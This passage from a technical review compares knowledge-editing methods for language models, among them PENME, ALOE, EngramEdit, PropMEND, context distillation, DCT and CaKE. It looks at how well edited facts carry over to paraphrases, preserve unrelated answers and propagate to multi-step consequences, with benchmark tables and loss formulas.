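PENME then gives each edit its own radius, equal to the distance from the edit to its farthest training paraphrase plus a small margin. The next table compares PENME with GRACE after 2,000 CounterFact edits. CounterFact is a harder test of locality than ZsRE because its irrelevant prompts resemble the edits.

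| Model | GRACE, paraphrases | GRACE, locality | PENME, paraphrases | PENME, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 14.0% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 0.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.2% | 99.7% | 90.6% | 86.9% |

PENME had much more information than GRACE because its training data included paraphrases and irrelevant prompts for the edits in the test, while GRACE uses one prompt per edit. The GRACE baseline may also be poorly tuned, since it reproduced only 10% of the ZsRE edits in Llama-2-7b, compared with 93% in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

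A stricter version trained the projection on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then froze it. In Llama-2-7b, it still scored 81.8% on paraphrases and 87.1% on locality, so the projection learned something general about wording and meaning in this kind of sentence. On ZsRE questions, the same projection scored 79.2% on paraphrases and 71.6% on locality, compared with 96.6% and 98.7% for a projection trained on ZsRE.

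The new space reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Unseen paraphrases tended to lie farther from the edit than the training paraphrases, and unseen irrelevant prompts tended to lie closer to it than the nearest irrelevant training prompt. Both shifts narrow the gap where the radius has to fall. When Rizwan and colleagues increased the allowance, PENME caught more paraphrases, but locality gradually declined.

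### What should a key contain?

ROME's key identifies only the entity, so several facts about one person interfere with one another. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) compared an entity-neutral key, which identifies only the question, with a key computed from the full request. On 632 CounterFact edits, the entity-neutral keys mapped to only 179 distinct addresses, so many edits shared one, while the full-request keys were all different. In a test with synthetic writes, the right edit ranked first in 69.8% of cases with entity-neutral keys and 99.8% with full-request keys.

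ALOE adds its edits to one feed-forward layer, so it isn't a separate memory in the way GRACE is. Each edit has an address vector and a write vector. The layer adds the write vector scaled by a gate, which opens when the hidden state points in the direction of the address vector and is exactly zero below a threshold. Training uses paraphrases, unrelated prompts, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation, which are the hardest negatives.

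This trains the addresses to distinguish facts about the same entity. When Li and colleagues matched a query against 16 keys for the same subject but the wrong relation, the learned addresses ranked the right edit first 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for unprocessed hidden states. On prompts about subjects absent from the training data, the addresses also accepted 99.1% of the queries they should accept.

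Most of that ability disappeared in the finished model. After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate averaged 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrased ones, so most rephrased requests received almost none of the edit. Across three models and three benchmarks, ALOE preserved at least 98.1% of unrelated answers but answered only 21.7–47.2% of rephrased questions correctly.

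Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the gates, which rarely open for wordings far from the training paraphrases. In an ablation, calibrating the gates' strict thresholds added 96.5 points of locality and slightly reduced generalisation. A key built from the full request therefore stops edits from colliding, but it also contains the wording, so the threshold that excludes other questions also excludes most paraphrases.

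An explicit gate doesn't always outperform ordinary weight editing either. On ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, the weight editor AlphaEdit answered 89.1% of paraphrases correctly and the gated ALOE 46.4%, and both preserved all unrelated answers. AlphaEdit was less consistent, though, and on CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it preserved only 32.5% of unrelated answers while answering 81.3% of paraphrases correctly.

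### A memory addressed by word sequences

Some recent models have a built-in memory indexed by literal token sequences. At each position, the model looks up learned vectors for the short sequences that end there and adds their contribution to its computation. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edit this memory in LongCat-Flash-Lite, where the lookup tables hold 31.4 billion of the model's 68.5 billion weights. They report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs.

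LongCat looks up vectors for sequences of two, three and four tokens and feeds the result into its first layer. EngramEdit changes the vectors for the sequences that end at the subject's last token. The new fact therefore enters the residual stream at the entity's name, before any attention or feed-forward layer.

The method first has the model write four rewordings of the edit prompt, with different words in front of the name. Gradient descent then finds one change to the memory's output that produces the new answer in all of them. Finally, a least-squares step divides this change among the stored sequences. If $b_p$ is the change that wording $p$ needs, $u_j$ the update to sequence $j$, and $A_{pj}$ is 1 if the wording contains the sequence and 0 if not, the method minimises

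$$\sum_p \Big\|\sum_j A_{pj}\,u_j - b_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common sequences, because more unrelated text contains them.

A small example shows why the extra wordings matter. Suppose "Slovenia" takes two tokens, so the two-token sequence is the name and the four-token sequence adds the two tokens before it. The example ignores three-token sequences and sets the penalties to 4 for the name and 1 for each longer sequence. With one wording, the formula assigns 4/9 of the intended change to the longer sequence and 1/9 to the name, so a new sentence that shares only the name gets 11% of the change. With five wordings, each with different text before the name, the name's share rises to 5/13, or 38%. This happens because the five sentences share only the name, so a change stored there applies to all of them.

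After 2,000 CounterFact edits, EngramEdit succeeded on 75.0% of held-out paraphrases without generated wordings and 97.0% with four. On ZsRE, adding generated wordings raised its score from 83.4% to 93.7%. Plain fine-tuning of the same vectors gained even more from the extra wordings on CounterFact, rising from 59.1% to 90.7%, so much of the benefit comes from covering more sequences. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell only from 86.8% before editing to 85.2%. The CounterFact scores use a lenient criterion similar to the ROME paper's.

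Half of EngramEdit's remaining failures came from the roughly 2% of held-out paraphrases that contained none of the sequences it had updated for their fact. The overall failure rate was 3%, so about three-quarters of these paraphrases must have failed. A name of two or more tokens always contains at least one sequence, so these paraphrases presumably involve single-token names or names that split into different tokens in different places.

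### Aliases and consequences

Entity-attached storage should handle aliases for the entity as well as reworded questions. The paraphrases in CounterFact and ZsRE generally keep the entity's name, so the scores above provide little evidence about aliases. The designs suggest that results on aliases would differ.

EngramEdit's performance on an alias should depend on how the alias is spelled. "The Republic of Slovenia" ends with the same tokens as "Slovenia" and would probably retrieve at least part of the change. "Prince Roger Nelson" doesn't end like "Prince", so it would retrieve nothing, even if later layers represent both names as the same musician. WISE acts after the model has usually identified the entity, so it could do well on aliases, as T-Patcher did, though T-Patcher also changed neighbouring facts. PENME compares states from an early layer, where two names for one person may still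 have dissimilar states, although its training paraphrases could include aliases.

Questions about an edit's consequences, such as the onward and bridge questions in RippleEdits, are a more basic problem for these systems. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits behaviours in isolation. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. WISE's copy is in layer 27, which leaves four layers for any further lookup.

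The main version of PENME stores the new answer as text and outputs it whenever a prompt falls within the radius. After an edit placing Slovenia in Antarctica, if asked for the highest mountain on Slovenia's continent, it could only return "Antarctica" or leave the question to the unedited model. Rizwan and colleagues also tried putting the retrieved fact into the prompt, which would let the model reason with it, but they used this to test longer text, not the consequences of an edit.

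ALOE's training may stop an edit from carrying over to the facts that follow from it. A question about that mountain names the same subject but asks for a different relation, and ALOE's hard negatives teach the gate to exclude such prompts. Those hard negatives also keep the edit from changing answers about Slovenia's capital and language. To separate the two cases, the training data would have to mark which other questions about Slovenia depend on its continent.

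Cai and colleagues used 3,000 MQuAKE cases to test whether an edit also changed the answers that depend on it. The table compares EngramEdit with fine-tuning, which did best among the other methods when the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, direct answer | 7.9% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
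| Fine-tuning, written reasoning | 12.6% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| EngramEdit, written reasoning | 36.9% | 20.1% | 15.1% |

Written reasoning nearly quadrupled EngramEdit's score on two-step questions, presumably because it puts the intermediate entity's name into the text, as it did for ROME. An edit to that entity can't take effect unless the name is written, because the lookup uses only the tokens in the text, not the model's internal representation of the entity.

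The low direct scores are more surprising for questions that name the edited entity and require the model to continue from the new object. In these questions, the change enters before the first layer, so the low scores can't be due to it arriving too late. The vector may lead the model to output the new object without representing it in a form that the next lookup can use, as Shi proposed for fine-tuned models. Testing this would require separate scores for onward and bridge questions, like those He and colleagues reported for ROME.

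## Can a training objective make a new fact reach its consequences?

Most fine-tuning and editing methods optimise the new fact and leave its consequences to follow if they can. The ordinary training loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. If $z$ is the score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

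When the model gives "Antarctica" a probability of 1% after "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", training pushes its score up with almost maximum force. At 99%, the push is only a hundredth of the maximum. By then training may have made a change that works only in this sentence, and the loss does little more to make the fact available elsewhere. Dai and colleagues suspected the same cause when their models memorised facts but never learned to chain them.

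In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo on one-sentence definitions of entities new to it. Within five to ten updates, the model predicted the definitions almost perfectly, but its predictions of other sentences about the entities did not keep improving with further updates.

The usual definition of a good edit doesn't require the model to update the fact's consequences either. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) define generality as giving the new answer to inputs equivalent to the edited one, and locality as keeping the old answer to everything else. If an edit moves Slovenia to Antarctica, the highest mountain on Slovenia's continent becomes Mount Vinson. A question about that mountain has a different answer from the edited question, so the two aren't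 equivalent, and a literal reading of locality requires the model to keep naming a mountain in Europe.

### A network that rewrites the gradient

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) describes and builds on MEND, a method that uses a separately trained network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. This network is called a hypernetwork because its output changes another network's weights.

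Let $u$ be the vector entering a weight matrix $W$ at one token, and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. The gradient for the whole matrix is the product $\delta u^T$. The hypernetwork therefore needs only the two vectors, not the full matrix of gradients. It replaces them with $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the edit is

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^T$$

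where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. A text with many tokens contributes a sum of such products, one for each token.

This has the same form as a ROME update. For any key $k$, the matrix's output changes by $-\alpha(\tilde{u}^T k)\,\tilde{\delta}$, so $\tilde{u}$ determines which prompts the edit affects and $\tilde{\delta}$ determines how their outputs change. In the earlier two-number example, "Slovenia" had the key $(2, 1)$ and another country had $(2, -1)$. A plain gradient step with $u = (2, 1)$ gives the other country $3/5$ of Slovenia's change. If the hypernetwork replaces $u$ with $(0.5, 1)$, the other country's output doesn't change. ROME calculates this correction from the covariance of ordinary keys, while MEND learns its own from examples.

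What it learns depends on the loss used to train it. For an edit with question $x$ and answer $y$, MEND minimises

$$-c\,\log p_{\tilde{W}}(y \mid x') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\right)$$

where $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, $x_{\text{loc}}$ is an unrelated question and $c$ is typically 0.1. This rewards correct answers to paraphrases and penalises changes elsewhere, but never asks about a consequence. That fits MEND's earlier results on GPT-J, which were much better on paraphrases than on onward composition.

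### Putting the consequences into the outer loss

PropMEND keeps MEND's hypernetwork and changes both losses. The inner loss, which supplies the gradient, is next-token prediction on the new text $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}} = -\log p_W(f)$$

The outer loss, which trains the hypernetwork, replaces the paraphrase with $P$ questions $q_i$ that follow from the text, with answers $a_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}} = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\right)$$

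One of Liu and colleagues' invented passages says that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. A training step on this passage works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage with its original weights. Backpropagation of the inner loss gives a $u$ and a $\delta$ for each token in every target layer.
2. The hypernetwork transforms these vectors and produces temporary weights $\tilde{W}$.
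3. Using $\tilde{W}$ and without the passage in its prompt, the model answers "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?" The loss is low if it gives "USD" a high probability.
4. The model processes an unrelated question with both $W$ and $\tilde{W}$, and the second term of the outer loss measures how much its predictions differ.
5. Backpropagation carries the outer loss through $\tilde{W}$ to the hypernetwork, whose weights then change slightly. Training discards $\tilde{W}$ and moves on to another passage.

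After training, an edit needs only the first two steps. PropMEND doesn't need questions about the new fact's consequences to insert it, which is its main advantage over methods that generate training text for every new fact.

### Copying the new answer is not propagation

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with Llama 3.2 1B, after training the hypernetwork on separate edits. The correct answer often appears in the edited sentence, so a model can score well by repeating the new object. Liu and colleagues therefore scored those questions separately. The last column covers answers that should stay the same, excluding the few that also appear in the edit.

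| Llama 3.2 1B on RippleEdits (%) | Consequence, answer in the edit | Consequence, answer not in the edit | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

Fine-tuning scored 76.0% when the edit contained the answer, but scored below the unedited model when it didn't. PropMEND matched the prompt on the harder questions. On onward composition alone, PropMEND scored 27.7%, compared with 11.0% for the unedited model and 10.4% for fine-tuning.

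The split also changes how to interpret older RippleEdits results. Every alias and bridge question in this test set has an answer that appears in the edit, so a high bridge score is weak evidence that the model worked out the bridge entity. Fine-tuning scored 93.0% on aliases and 89.3% on bridge questions, while reducing accuracy on the subject's other attributes from 29.0% to 17.8%.

PropMEND raised accuracy on unchanged facts from 27.7% to 35.4%, which is suspicious because an edit should not affect these answers. The hypernetwork may have learned which answers are common in the RippleEdits benchmark, or how they are phrased. This could also explain some of the gain on consequence questions.

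### New entities and new relations

Many questions in RippleEdits also involve obscure entities, so a model may fail because it hasn't learned the second fact. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from 189 well-known entities and 38 relations that small models have usually learned. Each passage connects an invented person or company to three real entities, as with Jacobson and his countries.

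The invented subject is always new at test time. The test sets differ in whether the hypernetwork's training included the real entity (such as the US) and the relation in the second step (such as currency). The table gives accuracy on two-step questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. The larger version of PropMEND had a hypernetwork with 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million, trained on 30,000 passages instead of 4,000.

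| Method (%) | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger version | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Passage in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

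When both parts of the second step were familiar, the larger version was nearly perfect and did much better than putting the new fact in the prompt. That lead is a reason for doubt, because the prompt already makes the fact fully available, so the hypernetwork must be adding something else. It had seen US currency questions many times in training and could have learned to write "USD" directly into the update whenever a passage mentions the US. Accuracy on ordinary questions such as "What is the currency of the U.S.?" also rose from 91.2% to 96.0% after editing, although the passages contain no information about currencies.

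When both the entity and the relation were new, the hypernetwork had no such answer to write. PropMEND then raised accuracy by 8.6 points, about a fifth of the prompt's 42.8-point gain, and the larger version did no better. Even this test overlaps somewhat with the training data. "Giant panda" counts as a new entity although "panda" was in training, and the new relation about a language's script closely resembles a training relation about its writing system.

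The middle columns are better evidence that the model sometimes reuses the fact. The hypernetwork was not trained on the answers for new entities, so they must usually come from the model's own knowledge. Some could still be good guesses, since Portugal and Italy use the euro, as do several training countries. PropMEND seems to learn partly how to make an entity usable with the relations it was trained on, and partly the answers from that training.

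The choice of outer loss mattered most. In a smaller version that edited only layers 18 to 22, replacing the consequence questions with paraphrases lowered accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. Editing the top five layers instead lowered accuracy to 41.2%. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar drop when the edits moved from layers 10–12 to 13–15. The layer-order argument predicts these drops from later edits, because earlier edits leave more layers for a second lookup.

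But layers 18 to 22 are still late, since Shi found that supplying the bridge entity to Qwen2.5-7B, also a 28-layer model, helped only in earlier layers. If the smaller model behaves similarly, many of PropMEND's edits are in layers too late for an ordinary second lookup, which again suggests that the update supplies the consequence itself.

Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time and short answers, and they report that PropMEND tends to damage longer generations.

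### Learning from the same model with the fact in its prompt

A model can usually reason from a fact in its prompt, and context distillation uses this ability to generate training data. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and student start with the same weights but receive different prompts. The student is trained to match, without the fact in its prompt, the outputs that the teacher produces with it. Layer-wise self-distillation instead matches two layers within one model.

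Padmanabhan and colleagues begin with the definition $d$ of a new entity and have a language model write five continuations. The teacher reads the definition followed by a continuation $c$, and the student reads only the continuation. If the entity's name ends at token $\ell$ of $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\right)$$

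For each possible next token, how training changes the student's score depends on the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. The gap is zero where the definition makes no difference, so the student learns only where the definition matters, and training can continue there after the student has memorised the definition. For example, given a definition of *Dracula* as a horror series, the teacher should assign a high probability to "scared" after "Dracula makes me", even if the sampled continuation uses another word.

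The loss covers only the tokens after the name, so the model can use the name in every prediction it is trained on. This should favour storing the fact in a way that the name alone can trigger, but the researchers didn't examine hidden states.

They tested inferences like the *Dracula* one with a multiple-choice set called Entity Inferences. A second set, ECBD, measures how well the model predicts words in Wikipedia sentences about new entities. These results use continuations written by GPT-3.5.

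| | Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo (accuracy) | ECBD, GPT-Neo (perplexity, lower is better) | ECBD, LLaMA-2-7B (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1% | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distillation | 65.9% | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 21.9 | 7.2 |

On ECBD, distillation recovered around 60% of the improvement from putting the definition in the prompt. On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning on the definition reduced accuracy on other entities from 34.1% to 18.3%, while distillation reduced it only to 32.5%. Distillation was less effective at overwriting known facts. On CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, distillation succeeded on 68.0% of paraphrases, compared with 95.3% for ROME.

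GPT-3.5 may have written some of the tested inferences into the continuations, so Padmanabhan and colleagues used continuations about other entities instead and put the right entity's name in front. GPT-Neo's perplexity still fell to 26.7, keeping three-quarters of the original gain. When they kept the right continuations but used a random definition, perplexity rose to 33.6, so the gain comes mainly from the definition.

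This test rules out most cases where the student trains directly on text that states the consequences, but the teacher's probabilities can contain them too. If the teacher predicts "scared" at some point in an unrelated sentence, the student learns that association directly. A stricter test would use a consequence for which the teacher's predictions barely changed on any training token.

### When the answer is already in the context

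In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) use a simpler form of context distillation that trains on generated text instead of the teacher's probabilities. Their dataset has 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about what follows from them. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y) \cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

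Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights wrote paraphrases of each news item, paragraphs about its implications, or questions that they then answered with the news in the prompt. Fine-tuning used the ordinary next-token loss on the generated responses. Paraphrases were ineffective in the 14-billion-weight model, while implications and questions helped considerably. With generated questions, the larger models became nearly as accurate in mathematics and coding as they were with the news in the prompt, but they fell further short in the other subjects.

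The mathematics results are fairly good evidence of reuse because a model can't memorise an answer for every possible pair of numbers. But if the news is that Andres Patel has become the fastest man over 100 metres, a generated training question could easily match the test question. Park and colleagues generated 1,024 training conversations per item, which makes such overlap likely. Testing only on numbers absent from those conversations would strengthen the mathematics results.

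But the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so a model could recall the definition of addiplication, write it down and then apply it. That would show that the model can reuse the fact in text, not that the fact becomes available early enough for a second lookup inside the network. The researchers also used the evaluation questions to choose the best checkpoint for each run, which somewhat inflates the scores.

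Park and colleagues got their most informative result when they left the news in the prompt during training, followed by the same generated questions and answers. Learning almost disappeared for every model size and every type of generated text, an effect they call contextual shadowing. The model can work out the answer from the news in the prompt, so the loss on the answer is already low and training does little to store the news in the weights. The same thing could happen when a model trains on a textbook that defines a term and uses it a page later.

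*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) presents DiSC, a method that avoids this problem without generating text. It splits a document in two and trains the student to predict the second part without seeing the first, while the teacher sees both. The student therefore has to rely on its weights for the information in the first part. This trains only the inferences needed to predict the second part, so a fair test would use consequences that the document doesn't state.

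In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student learns from text that it generates itself. Strict accuracy was 75% when the teacher saw only the source article and 89% when the teacher also saw a worked answer. The extra 14 points depend on supervision with answers, so they are weak evidence of what a student can derive from the article.

### Training on generated implications

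Deductive Closure Training (DCT) makes the consequences part of the training text on purpose. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, prompt a model to write statements that follow from a new fact, discard those that are inconsistent with it, and fine-tune on the rest. If $r$ is a statement and $t_r$ is 1 when the method keeps it and 0 otherwise, training maximises

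$$\sum_r t_r \log p(r)$$

In one version, the model writes down related facts and then combines them with the new one. Training on the combined statement teaches the model the consequence directly, much as training on EntiGraph's links between entities does.

Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on MQuAKE, with three multi-step questions per edit. Their context distillation baseline follows Padmanabhan and colleagues.

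| MQuAKE accuracy (%) | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Context distillation | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| DCT, direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| DCT, implications using related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

DCT was the best of these methods throughout, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of edits grew. The scores for ten edits are imprecise because each run had only 30 questions. Context distillation did no better than fine-tuning in most columns, unlike on new entities. Its continuations may rarely require the second fact in a chain, in which case the student learns nothing about that fact from the teacher.

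Reversal questions give clearer evidence of what DCT stores. Neither the enrichment pathway nor the recall pathway supplies a fact in reverse, so success suggests that the reversed fact was in the training text. After training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 2.2% of questions asking for the parent's child, and the DCT model answered 48.3%. "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" naturally implies that Karen's child is Jennifer, which is also the test answer. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt tailored to this benchmark could easily regenerate all the test examples. They used a general prompt to avoid this, but it can still produce some of them.

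One could test whether DCT also makes facts reusable by removing every generated statement that contains the answer to a test question and training again. If accuracy fell to the level of fine-tuning, the method would have stored consequences one by one. That may still be useful when developers know which consequences matter, but nobody can write down every consequence of a fact.

### Practising the two-step computation

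*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also generates training text, but chooses text that trains the model to use the new fact at different stages of a two-step computation. The paper first examines why unedited models fail two-step questions even when they have learned both facts. It takes queries from *Hopping Too Late* and looks for the bridge entity at the end of the first step's description and at the last token of the prompt.

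When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity was detectable at the last token in 67.8% of queries, first appearing at layer 13.2 on average. For bridge entities and second steps that the model never combined successfully, the bridge entity was detectable in only 17.7% of queries, first appearing at layer 21.1 on average. In a third group of queries, the model could take the same second step from another starting point. The bridge entity was detectable in 59.8% of these queries, but the answer appeared in only 22.7%.

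Copying the hidden state from the end of the description to the last token was usually the best repair when the bridge entity hadn't reached that token. Back-patching worked better when the entity had reached it but hadn't triggered the second step. A new fact can therefore fail to reach its consequences because attention doesn't carry the bridge entity to the last token, or because the signal is too weak when it gets there.

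CaKE's training tasks give entities arbitrary temporary features, as in "Japan is colored green. The capital city of the country colored in green is". If an edit has changed Japan's capital, the model has to identify Japan from the prompt and then retrieve the new capital. The benchmark's questions don't involve the color, so the model can practice these two steps without the training text stating the benchmark answers through the usual intermediate facts.

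The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE's invented changes, for separate steps and whole chains, and on chains affected by real changes.

| Model and method (%) | Separate steps, invented changes | Chains, invented changes | Chains, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B: MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B: WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B: LoRA fine-tuning | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
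| Llama 3 8B: CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 70B: LoRA fine-tuning | 93.1 | 53.2 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3 70B: CaKE | 93.5 | 65.4 | 94.6 |

In the 8B model, CaKE beats LoRA partly because it learns the separate steps better. The 70B comparison is fairer because both methods learned the steps about equally well. CaKE still led there by 12.2 points on invented changes and 4.0 on real ones, which is the best sign in these results that its training improves how the model combines the steps.

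Copying may explain some of the gain. If the edited fact is the last step of a chain, the correct answer is the new object, and CaKE's tasks train the model to produce that object in response to indirect descriptions. Liu and colleagues decided not to use a corrected version of MQuAKE because, in their preliminary study, every answer appeared in the injected facts. The versions used for CaKE may not be as easy. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an edit makes Eddie Mathews a British citizen, so a question about his country's capital should lead to London, which the edit doesn't mention. Scoring such chains separately would show whether the model can use the new fact to reach an answer that the editing text never stated.

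### Changing the second fact afterwards

Removing answers from the training text and holding out relations both depend on knowing everything the training taught. A more direct test would keep the new fact and change the other fact in the chain. Suppose training has taught a model that Slovenia is in Antarctica, and the model correctly names Mount Vinson as the highest mountain on Slovenia's continent. A second edit then makes another mountain Antarctica's highest, without mentioning Slovenia. The model should now name the new mountain if it works out the answer from the two facts, but it should still name Mount Vinson if the first round of training stored that answer as a fact about Slovenia.

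The test needs a control, since the second edit may not work in two-step questions at all. Researchers could choose a place the model already associates with Antarctica, such as the South Pole, and ask for the highest mountain on its continent. If that answer changes and Slovenia's doesn't, the consequence was stored separately. If neither changes, the second edit failed and researchers can't conclude anything about the first. The same procedure would work for PropMEND, context distillation, DCT and CaKE without access to their training text.
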